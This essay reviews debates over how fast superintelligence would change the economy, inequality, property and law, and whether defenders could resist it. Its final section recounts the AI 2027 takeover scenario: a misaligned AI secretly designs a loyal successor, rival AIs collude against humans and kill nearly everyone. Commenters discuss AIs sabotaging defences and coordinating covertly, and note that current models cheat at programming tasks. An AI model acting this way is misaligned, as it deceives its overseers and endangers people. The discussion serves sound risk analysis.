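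Radiology has outlasted predictions of its end. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists do anything better than AI, and he wonders whether a job is more than a bundle of tasks. A simpler explanation is that radiologists also perform biopsies, talk to patients and advise surgeons, which a program that only reads scans can't do. Strong AGI could do at least the cognitive tasks, so radiology would be a much better test of institutional delay after strong AGI than it is now.

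How much delay remains depends heavily on the industry.

Strong AGI would remove most of the delay in getting new software to customers. It could decide what to build, write it, test it and explain it to the customer, who could have it the same day. Some customers would still take months to approve it, and an air traffic authority might take decades. But new firms can enter most software markets without a licence, so those that adopt new software quickly would put competitive pressure on the rest. AI laboratories are their own customers for research software, so they would hardly have to wait.

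A superintelligence could find promising drugs, design the trials and write the applications for approval, but patients would still have to take the drugs and be monitored over time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Safety testing is harder to speed up. However good the drug is, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, and it has to last five years if the side effect takes that long to appear.

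Superintelligence could have a large effect on medicine even if drug trials delayed it for years. Suppose trials take eight years and one drug in ten succeeds. If a superintelligence chose drugs so well that nine in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce nine times as many medicines. None would arrive before the eighth year, but medicine could change enormously soon afterwards. For the world to stay the same, the regulator would have to limit how many drugs it approves as well as how quickly it approves them.

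**House building.** Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best here. An AI architect could finish the plans in a minute, but the builder would still need land, a permit, materials and either workers or robots. Neighbours may object, and they have political influence because they vote. AI could help them object more effectively. Even without opposition, the housing stock would change slowly because houses last a long time. The United States has nearly 150 million homes and builds about 1.5 million a year. If it built five times as many each year and nobody demolished any, two thirds of the homes standing after ten years would be ones that already exist today.

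A street could therefore look much the same a decade after superintelligence arrives, even though the people living on it use medicines and software that nobody can imagine now. Its appearance would be a poor measure of how fast things had changed.

### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk. They agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology, because it would take over the new tasks that displaced workers might otherwise move to.

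Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI could appear in the next few years. They therefore don't defend the scenario that others use their argument to support, in which strong AGI appears that soon and then takes half a century to spread.

They think strong AGI depends on both a system and its environment. To be good at running hospitals, for example, an AI has to be able to run them with their actual records, staff, patients and laws, and it can learn this only by working in hospitals. On this view, scaling up language models in a laboratory won't produce strong AGI, and the need for experience outside the laboratory limits how fast anyone can build it. If strong AGI comes gradually, they think their framework might stay useful along the way, but they decline to predict what happens at the end.

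*AI 2027* predicts that a laboratory will get most of the way to superintelligence by automating its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively at the time of their joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that test scores overstate how useful AI is, but they see a smaller gap than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and they think some tests of research skill are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

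*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor both treat it as plausible that AI still won't be able to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. *AI 2027* predicts that developers will fix such failures, probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. These failures matter because a firm can't hand over a whole job to a system that occasionally books the wrong flight and then reports that it booked the right one.

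Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI improving its own design wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. In their guide, they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

The word "normal" can hide how much change Narayanan accepts. In an interview, he describes AI to which chief executives could hand over most or all of their big decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the interview and asks how such a system could be a normal technology. Narayanan would presumably answer that people had chosen to hand over the decisions, and over many years. Even so, a world where AI makes most decisions for large companies is quite different from ours.

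### Great capability and mild effects

Some people seem to expect extremely capable AI long before it has much effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that labour would be fully automated only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which makes the survey look like a forecast of 69 years of slow diffusion.

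However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. The gap between the answers probably reflects how people respond to different wording more than how quickly AI would spread.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicts a mild transition in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He thinks humanity is close to building superintelligence, yet expects people in the 2030s still to love their families, play games and swim in lakes. The same essay also predicts that intelligence and energy will become extremely abundant, that robots will build more robots, and that whole classes of jobs will disappear. Altman claims that people will get used to each change as it comes. He may be right, since people get used to most things, but their ability to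 adapt isn't a reason to expect the economy to change slowly.

In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that AI's capabilities were growing fast and that its use was also growing fast, though somewhat behind. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A small start-up can adopt a coding assistant at once, while a large company may spend months on legal and security checks before its programmers can use it.

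Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion for what are really gaps in the models' abilities. An AI that could do a person's job should be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all the company's files and messages in minutes, and whatever one copy learned, the others could learn too. Companies spend enormous sums on hiring people, which is risky because an employer can't be sure how good a stranger is. With AI, a firm could copy a worker that had already proved itself.

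Patel's argument is convincing for office work. If firms would quickly adopt an AI that could do whole jobs, the fact that they haven't suggests that no such AI exists yet. Slow adoption would then be a reason to expect strong AGI later, rather than to expect it to spread slowly once it arrives. Amodei's security checks could delay even a perfect AI worker, but they take months, so they can't explain a familiar economy twenty years after superintelligence.

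### What today's adoption can tell us

AI has spread quickly by some measures. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. The Census Bureau's surveys of businesses show lower use than surveys of workers do.

AI adoption looks smaller when measured by hours of use than by number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in an hour with AI. If that hourly gain never improved, AI would raise output by only about 15 per cent even if it assisted 62 per cent of working hours, the share the Chicago economists expected by 2050.

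In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but seemed to have only a modest effect on real software engineering. The bottleneck formula suggests one reason. Suppose writing code is 40 per cent of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by only 36 per cent. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 67 per cent.

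The other 60 per cent includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and persuading customers to try it. Today's AI leaves much of this to people, but a strong AGI could do nearly all of it, so the present bottleneck is a poor guide to how many programs it could release. Demand may be a more lasting limit, because customers have limited time and may not want three times as many apps.

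Current AI adoption is a poor basis for predicting how fast superintelligence would spread. Suppose one economist thinks institutions would delay even a superintelligence for fifty years, and another thinks firms would adopt it within three. Both should expect today's unreliable assistants to spread unevenly and raise productivity only a little, so neither has much reason to change her mind when the data match that prediction. Rapid adoption of chatbots is also weak evidence for the second economist, since typing a question into a free website requires almost none of the changes that made electrification slow.

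Better evidence that superintelligence could spread slowly would come from work that AI can already do from start to finish, more cheaply and reliably than people, and that the law allows it to do. If firms kept their human staff on this work for ten years, and cheaper competitors failed to displace those firms, slow spread would be much more plausible.

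## Whether property, law and work would keep their present form

Slow adoption would only delay the effects of superintelligence. Some writers imagine that machines have already taken over all the work, but still assume that people own companies, leave money to their children and pay taxes to elected governments. Trammell and Patel (2025) describe such a world in unusual detail in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think that unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when AI replaced labour, or to their heirs.

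### The case for runaway inequality

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, buildings and machines. A third hammer isn't much use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 per cent.

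Under full automation, robots wouldn't need workers to operate them, so they would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could make every product, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs and even earn high wages.

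Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which are of little use to robots, while the richest tenth own 93 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a figure of around 0.95. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

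Inequality would then keep growing, because differences in saving compound. Suppose capital earns 30 per cent a year. A few thrifty families reinvest 90 per cent of that return, so their wealth grows by 27 per cent a year. Everyone else reinvests 60 per cent, and their wealth grows by 18 per cent. If the thrifty families start with 1 per cent of all wealth, they own about 28 per cent after fifty years and 94 per cent after a century.

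In this invented example, everyone else also becomes nearly 4,000 times richer in the first fifty years, so inequality need not mean poverty. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth to multiply. Today those people can earn a wage, and poor countries can catch up with rich ones by importing machines for their workers to use. Neither would be possible for people whose labour nobody needed.

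A government could tax the rich and share out the money. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one way than it is now, because nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work. But investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. If they earn 5 per cent a year and invest all of those earnings in a lower-tax country, it will have twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax country after about a decade. If they earn 100 per cent a year, this takes no more than a year. The tax would therefore have to cover nearly the whole world.

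### What the argument assumes

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls this "basic math". His complaint is about the premises, many of which he thinks Trammell and Patel never notice. These are the ones they state:

- AI and robots can replace all human labour.
- The rich save more than other people, or earn higher returns.
- The world is stable enough for wealth to pass down through the generations.
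- Governments don't redistribute much.

Mowshowitz adds four that he finds between the lines:

- Humans survive and do well.
- Humans go on owning most of the capital.
- Humans control their own decisions, and invest sensibly while surrounded by much cleverer minds.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much of it one person has.

The proposed tax also requires a human government that can make the owners pay. Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect all of this in a world where machines that outperform people at everything are multiplying without limit, or to think that the distribution of wealth among humans would be the main worry there.

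Trammell and Patel have a good answer to anyone who accuses them of contradicting themselves, because their claim was conditional. They say their aim is "just to explore what follows if we accept" Piketty's model and believe that AI will make capital the source of growth. They make no claim about when AGI will arrive and warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

This answer is weaker against someone who objects to the essay as a forecast, because parts of the essay read like one. The subtitle says that Piketty is "probably right about the future". In his note recommending the essay to readers, Patel says that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient AI investors controlling all the galaxies. He mentions no other condition there. The essay also tells readers who want a share of the future to accumulate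 capital early and get into private AI companies, which is good advice only if shares in those companies are still honored afterwards.

### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel expect future entrepreneurs to be capital that people own and hand down. Calling an AI capital means, by definition, that its owner gets paid for its work. The label fits a tractor, which can't learn a new job or decide what to plant. A strong AGI could do both, so it would resemble a worker in everything except its legal status. If the law let AIs keep their earnings, the same income would count as wages, and labour's share of the economy could approach 100 per cent even if no human had a job.

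Mowshowitz argues that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, even if everyone respected human property. Trammell and Patel's reasoning supports this. They conclude that wealth will go to whoever is most patient, saves the most and can best commit to a plan, and they note that AIs may find commitment much easier than people do. An AI with no rent to pay and no children to raise could reinvest everything it earned, so the thrifty families in the example above could be AIs instead.

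Human owners might also keep legal title to their property but lose control over how it is used. Someone who can't follow what her companies are doing will have to accept her AI adviser's recommendations, much as a small child accepts her parents' decisions about her savings account. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one reader objects that economists usually treat preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. The objection matters because the essay's argument depends heavily on how much people choose to save. If AI advisers could make a family slightly more or less patient, they could determine whether its descendants had vast wealth or only a modest amount.

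Firms might not keep their present form either. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because it's sometimes cheaper to give an employee instructions than to negotiate a contract for every task. AI could make both much cheaper, so nobody knows whether firms would become enormous or be replaced by markets. It's also unclear how to count competitors when one AI can run as a million copies and then merge them. Part of Trammell and Patel's argument depends on the present arrangement, in which the fastest-growing companies stay private and only large investors can buy in. American private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, but accept that AI could reverse it by helping small investors value such companies or pool their savings.

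### Whether property rights would last

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares claiming legal ownership of a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Whether he is right depends largely on who controls the superintelligence.

If nobody controls the AI, people keep their property only as long as the AI has some reason to let them. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, doubts it would have one. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold because somebody is prepared to enforce them. The Aztecs were very rich, but the Spanish had the military power to take their gold and did so. Lermen adds that an AI that respected contracts to the letter could still talk people into signing everything away.

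Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI training environments to the leading laboratories, thinks AIs would have a reason to respect human property if they owned property themselves. In Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they come to depend on the same system as humans. Forty-nine American states could amend the constitution and divide up everything in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars. Assadi says they don't, partly because each would then wonder whether it was next. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

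Humans in Assadi's world might do no useful work and live off their investments. Filan asks why the AIs wouldn't take property from everyone who produces nothing and leave it secure for the rest. Assadi replies that AIs become obsolete too. An old model with savings would be in the same position as the humans, so it wouldn't want such a rule. Engineers might keep old AIs from becoming obsolete by upgrading them, but Assadi asks why they couldn't upgrade people as well. Filan answers that AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can inspect all of their artificial neurons.

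Assadi offers a mechanism, unlike most people who take property for granted. But a group can protect its members' property well without protecting anyone else's. Throughout the nineteenth century, the United States protected its citizens' farms and factories while taking most of the land where Native Americans lived. Lermen expects AIs to behave like this, making agreements among themselves that leave humans out. Assadi would be right only if there were many AIs of different abilities, most of them expected to become obsolete, and they couldn't agree on a rule that excluded only humans. The last condition is the hardest to believe, because an AI wondering whether it would be next could easily see that such a rule didn't apply to it.

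Assadi's proposal would protect human wealth by ending the ownership of AIs, which would also be one of the largest changes ever made to property law.

A small group might instead control the superintelligence. Lermen asks whether a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would resign because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. Ordinary shareholders would own only what the group let them own. Inequality could be as extreme as Trammell and Patel predict, but saving rates would have little to do with it.

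Property is most likely to survive if the superintelligence obeys the law. Scott Alexander defends this possibility in a comment under Lermen's post. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them, for example, to help users and respect the law. Alexander thinks companies may have little time to replace this approach between building an AI that works like a good remote employee and building a superintelligence. An executive who wanted the AI to serve him alone would have to get the change past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If the AI kept following such a specification, the new economy would grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value. Alexander presents this as one scenario among many. Other commenters answer that current models already depart from their specifications by cheating at programming tasks,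 and that a document written for chatbots gives little guidance on how a superintelligence should behave.

Even if property were safe from the machines, voters might still take some of it. Mowshowitz expects that if democratic control lasted, they would redistribute wealth on a massive scale. A low tax rate would be enough to end poverty. If the world economy became a hundred times larger, a tax of 1 per cent would raise as much as the whole world produces now, or about $12,500 a year for every person alive. Reducing inequality would take much higher taxes. Mowshowitz doesn't mind who owns the Andromeda galaxy as long as he can enjoy his own share in peace, whereas Patel thinks that such inequality would be wrong even if everyone were rich. Inheritance taxes, which Trammell and Patel favour, might raise little if medicine had made death rare. Property in other galaxies would also be hard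 to tax, since a tax demand would take two and a half million years to reach Andromeda.

### Laws that survive on paper

Voters can redistribute wealth only if they still have power. Some economists think that democracy spread because industry needed large numbers of workers, who could organise and strike, and that it might not last once those workers are no longer needed. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to destroy things can also give people power, and AI may spread that ability widely. They compare the problem to exercise, which people once got through work and began to get at the gym when work became sedentary. With some imagination, a society without human labour could find another way to give its citizens real power.

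The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people can go to the gym without permission, while citizens could remain dangerous to a government with a robot army only if it let them. The reader who commented under the essay points out that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state under such a threat would have a motive to reduce its population. Mowshowitz endorses a similar objection from the researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects humans to lose their capital, their capacity for useful violence and then their control of the state.

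If property survived, existing wealth might become more powerful. Today it is hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money to put into it, but SpaceX has achieved much more. Brilliant engineers are rare, hard to recognise and often uninterested in the highest offer. Firms could copy a brilliant AI, so rich people could buy results directly, and a poor person with a good idea would have nothing special to sell.

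Governments would also have less reason to look after people. A modern state needs educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has practical reasons to build schools and listen to complaints. If AI met all of these needs, schools would depend on goodwill or on laws nobody had bothered to change. The constitution and the tax code could read as they do now while the balance of power behind them was completely different. This continuity on paper is more believable than institutions continuing to work as before, which is what people who plan on today's institutions usually assume.

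### What human work would be worth

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to think that people would still have jobs. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to do. Peter Salib, a law professor, relies partly on this kind of trade when he argues, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that AIs with the right to hold property and make contracts would be less likely to attack humanity. Assadi says that Salib and his co-author imagine AIs hiring people for work such as maintaining data centres.

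Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or do 100 repairs, and a person can write one report or do one repair. The AI is a hundred times faster at repairs, but in the time it takes to do one, it could write ten reports, while the person could write only one. If AI time is scarce, the AI should write reports and pay the person to do repairs, at any price between one and ten reports per repair. If a report sells for a dollar, the person can earn up to $10 an hour.

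The $10 figure holds only if doing repairs would take the AI away from more valuable work. If a firm can start another copy for $1 an hour, and that copy does 100 repairs in an hour, nobody will pay a person more than one cent for a repair. In general, the highest wage a firm will pay is the hourly cost of running an AI divided by the number of times faster the AI does the job. Comparative advantage still holds, since the person is still relatively best at repairs and the wage is still above zero, but the person earns only ten cents for ten hours' work.

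Whether anyone can live on ten cents a day depends on prices. Competition also pushes the price of a report down to a tenth of a cent, so an hour of repairs still buys ten reports. The worker would be no worse off if food became cheaper as quickly as reports did, but food needs land and energy, which AI needs too. Once a landowner can earn more from a field by powering computers than by feeding a worker, he will want to cover it with solar panels. The computer programmer Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if an AI did everything he does, better and faster, for less than it costs him to eat.

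In practice the wage might be zero. An employer has to find workers, give them instructions, check what they do and wait for them to finish. If this costs more than the cent an hour their work is worth, the employer would lose money even if they worked for free. A job that paid one cent an hour would also be illegal in the United States, where the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so keeping today's labour law would put these workers out of work sooner.

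Some people would still earn a good living because customers wanted a human, just as artists kept hiring live models long after the invention of photography. Computing power might also stay scarce for some time, which would keep AI expensive and wages up. This is probably the best argument for human employment in the early years. But anyone who expects ordinary employment to continue indefinitely has to show that AI time will remain scarce or that customers will spend a lot on human service, because the principle of comparative advantage guarantees neither.

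### Multiplying the assumptions

Critics of economic writing about AGI sometimes point out that the uncertainty in its hidden assumptions compounds. If a conclusion depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). An analysis can therefore look reasonable at every step and still describe a very unlikely future.

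As with the five obstacles to cultivated meat, the multiplication is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If they aren't, the answer could be almost anything up to 60 per cent:

| How the ten assumptions are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.6% |
| The first is 60% likely, and each later one is 95% likely if those before it hold | 38% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 60% |
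| Three of them can never all be true at once | 0% |

Many of Trammell and Patel's premises support one another. If a superintelligence reliably obeys human law, then people probably survive, keep their property and have a government that can tax them. Multiplying the probabilities of these premises as if they were unrelated would be much too pessimistic. Other premises conflict. A lasting democracy makes it more likely that the government can collect taxes, but less likely that it will tolerate extreme inequality. Without democracy, whoever is in charge may not respect anyone's shares.

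A conclusion can also be true when one of its premises is false. If a few executives seized control of the superintelligence, property rights would have failed, but inequality would still be enormous. The chance that the story's ending is right is therefore higher than 0.6 per cent, which is the chance that the whole story is right.

Narrow models are still useful. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, kept losing track of different parts of Trammell and Patel's essay, so he separated the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. Separate claims like these are easier to check than an argument about everything at once. The economist Tom Holden objected to the second claim, arguing that a consumption tax could also equalise what people have after tax, and Trammell and Patel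 added a note accepting the point.

A model like this is most useful when people state its limits along with its conclusions. "If people own the machines and the law holds, inequality will grow" is a valuable warning to a legislator. "Your grandchildren will own galaxies" leaves out the assumption that property and law will persist, which the model can't establish.

### Whether there is anything in between

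Lewis Bollard worries that bans on cultivated meat might still be in force after AGI arrives. One objection from within the animal movement is that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it reaches a natural limit or people decide to stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. On this view, AI would not transform everything else while factory farming carries on.

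The objection corrects a real mistake, since advocates often assume AGI will speed up research and perfect the meat but leave the campaigning to them. An AGI would also be a better campaigner, lawyer and strategist than they are. A charity that spends years teaching its staff to use AI tools may find that the tools no longer need skilled users. Even an AI no more capable than a very talented person could put nearly everyone out of work, and it is hard to imagine that leaving farm politics undisturbed.

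But there are several futures in between. AI might become superhuman at work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or protein design, and stay mediocre at judgement and persuasion. It could then solve the science of cultivated meat but be little help in a legislature. This forecast is coherent, but it describes something less than AGI, so Bollard would have to say that this was what he meant.

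Governments might also build superintelligence and restrict it to a few uses, such as medicine and energy. The restrictions could plausibly last for some years while only a handful of huge data centres could run it, but this becomes less plausible as computing gets cheaper.

The most serious challenge to the claim that the world will be radically different is a scenario in which a superintelligence obeys the law in a country whose voters like things as they are. Everything else could change radically while one old practice continued because people wanted it to. Bullfighting, for example, has survived electricity, television and the internet, and Spanish law protects it as part of the national heritage.

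Factory farming, however, is unlikely to survive in this way. People may be attached to meat, and even to farmers, but hardly anyone is attached to crowded sheds, which producers use because they are cheap. If superintelligence made identical meat for a fraction of the price, the sheds would last only where the law kept the cheaper meat out. Other livestock farming could well survive as a luxury or a tradition. If superintelligence also made everyone rich, people who insisted on meat from a real animal could afford one that had lived in a field.

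It could still last for a few years, and people now kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food. Repealing a ban in advance would spare a great many of them if it brought the change forward by even a month in a small part of the world. Such work would also be useful if AGI took decades to arrive, which is accepted as a good reason for ordinary advocacy in the argument for the two-futures claim.

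## Whether rivals and defenders would stay as they are

Most unchanged-world scenarios are fairly comfortable, with people keeping their shares, jobs or farm lobbies. But a story in which everybody dies can also assume that part of the world stays the same. If one AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, the author has to explain why nobody else has become powerful enough to stop it.

### How the race ends in *AI 2027*

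*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in the one where OpenBrain keeps racing against China.

By September 2027, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has 10 per cent and is two months behind. OpenBrain's latest AI, Agent-4, does the company's research. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its makers tried to give it. Some of the safety staff find evidence of this, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a pause might let China take the lead. Agent-4 then secretly designs a superintelligent successor that is loyal to Agent-4.

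The rest of the world changes a great deal in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain releases the successor to the public in 2028, economic growth soars, and by the end of that year AI-run factories make a million robots a month. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to help each other against the humans. In 2029 both governments replace their AIs with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1, which they think will serve both countries. By then most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

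### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, although he expects AI to take longer. He objects that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's ability to produce things and defend themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario's infographic has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the ending where everyone dies. Buterin thinks people with such good medicine should be very hard to kill with a disease.

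He lists some defences that people are already developing, such as cleaner indoor air, sensors that detect new infections early, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, or about 18 together, which would be enough to stop even measles. People could presumably do better with a superintelligence to help. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put lamps and filters in our buildings.

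Buterin thinks an AI that already had a strong position to lose might not launch such an attack if there were a good chance that it would partly fail. He doesn't claim that humans would come through the attack unharmed.

Buterin's factor of 18 depends heavily on how widely people install the defences. Suppose someone with measles infects 15 others on average. If the defences work everywhere, that number falls below one and the disease dies out. If they cover only the places where half of all infections happen, each patient still infects about eight people. Defending half the world therefore achieves much less than half of what Buterin wants. He admits that his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but argues that *AI 2027* doesn't take place in today's world.

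Buterin makes a similar argument about computer security. An attacker who has the only superintelligent bug-finder will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing the software. He expects ordinary apps to stay buggy because companies would rather add features, but he thinks people would take more care over the systems that keep them alive. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and if they can't produce secure code, perhaps superintelligence isn't as powerful as it is in the scenario. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI will make attackers far more capable while programmers stay as careless as they are now, though it only works if the copies writing the code are on the programmers' side.

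Buterin proposes defending people against superhumanly persuasive AI by giving them AIs of their own. A voter's AI could check the persuasive AI's claims even if it were slightly weaker. Getting such a tool to everyone would take a long time, but he thinks it might be enough at first if politicians, civil servants and some programmers had one.

*AI 2027* relies on persuasion less than this suggests. OpenBrain's AI gives officials better advice than they can get elsewhere and does some ordinary lobbying. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If an official's own AI checked the advice, it might find very little wrong, because most of the advice would be excellent.

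Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's computer defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. For these defences to work, someone other than the leading AI must therefore control some of the world's advanced technology in 2029.

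### Whether any defender would be independent

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on Buterin's text. He wrote, "I don't see the contradiction." He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. In his scenario, the same AIs that then cure cancer and ageing later kill everyone.

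Kokotajlo concedes that, as far as he remembers, the scenario doesn't specify this either way. So Buterin found a missing explanation in the story, not a contradiction. A cure for cancer is good evidence of what the leading AI can do, but very weak evidence of what anyone could do without it.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski points out that the defences would also come from AI. If the best AIs have all formed an alliance against humans, they can fail to invent whatever would stop them, or invent a bad version.

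Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, thinks the AI might give itself away by doing this. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 best defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 more. If the experts suggested an excellent project that the AI had left out, the employees would have some reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replies that people could run the same test on OpenAI today. Outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and it might well be pursuing none of them. He expects that people would disagree about whether this was sinister and that nothing would happen.

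Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, says a company's whole staff has much more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company where everyone is suspicious, but in his story the managers already trust the AI and only a few junior people worry.

Davidson's test seems worth running because it takes few resources, and an AI that had to propose good defences would have fewer ways to win. But human experts can only notice a missing idea if humans can think of it, so the test would probably work better on an AI slightly above human level than on a superintelligence.

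The other possible source of defences is a rival company. Kokotajlo's main answer is that in the race ending nobody learns how to make a loyal AI until it's too late, so the personal analyst that Buterin wants to give every politician can't exist. More companies might not help much, because they all train AI on similar data with similar methods. Suppose five companies each have an even chance of making their AI trustworthy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent if their successes are unrelated, but only 50 per cent if they all use the same method and it works for all of them or for none.

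Untrustworthy AIs wouldn't necessarily cooperate with each other. Davidson suggests that one of them could inform on the others for a reward, and that courts and contracts make human promises easier to believe. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. He also expects very clever AIs to find ways to communicate with each other. *AI 2027* assumes that the American and Chinese AIs reach a deal and keep it. That is possible, but the scenario's ending depends on this extra assumption.

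The AI Futures Project has also explored closer races. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins with three strong American companies. One of them, OpenBrain, leads in AI research by only about a month, while DeepCent is more than six months behind.

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for a trustworthy rival to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson disagrees and thinks six months shouldn't matter much, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build.

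The dates in *AI 2027* support Davidson's point. OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a rival six months behind would have had about two years to prepare. With robots to install them, it could fit a lot of air filters in that time. But it couldn't easily stay in business and outside the leader's control for that long. The leading AI in the story spends those years winning the trust of the government and the army, so the rival's independence matters more than how fast it can build.

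Kokotajlo says that even if France had hack-proof computers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies together.

He concedes that real events will probably be messier than his story, which he and his co-authors had to keep short, and that defenders have a better chance if AI takes longer to arrive. He also shares Buterin's worry about plans to build one dominant AI and make sure it's benevolent. But he wants the strongest AIs at any given time to be trustworthy, because he doesn't think defences alone could hold off a superintelligence that wasn't.

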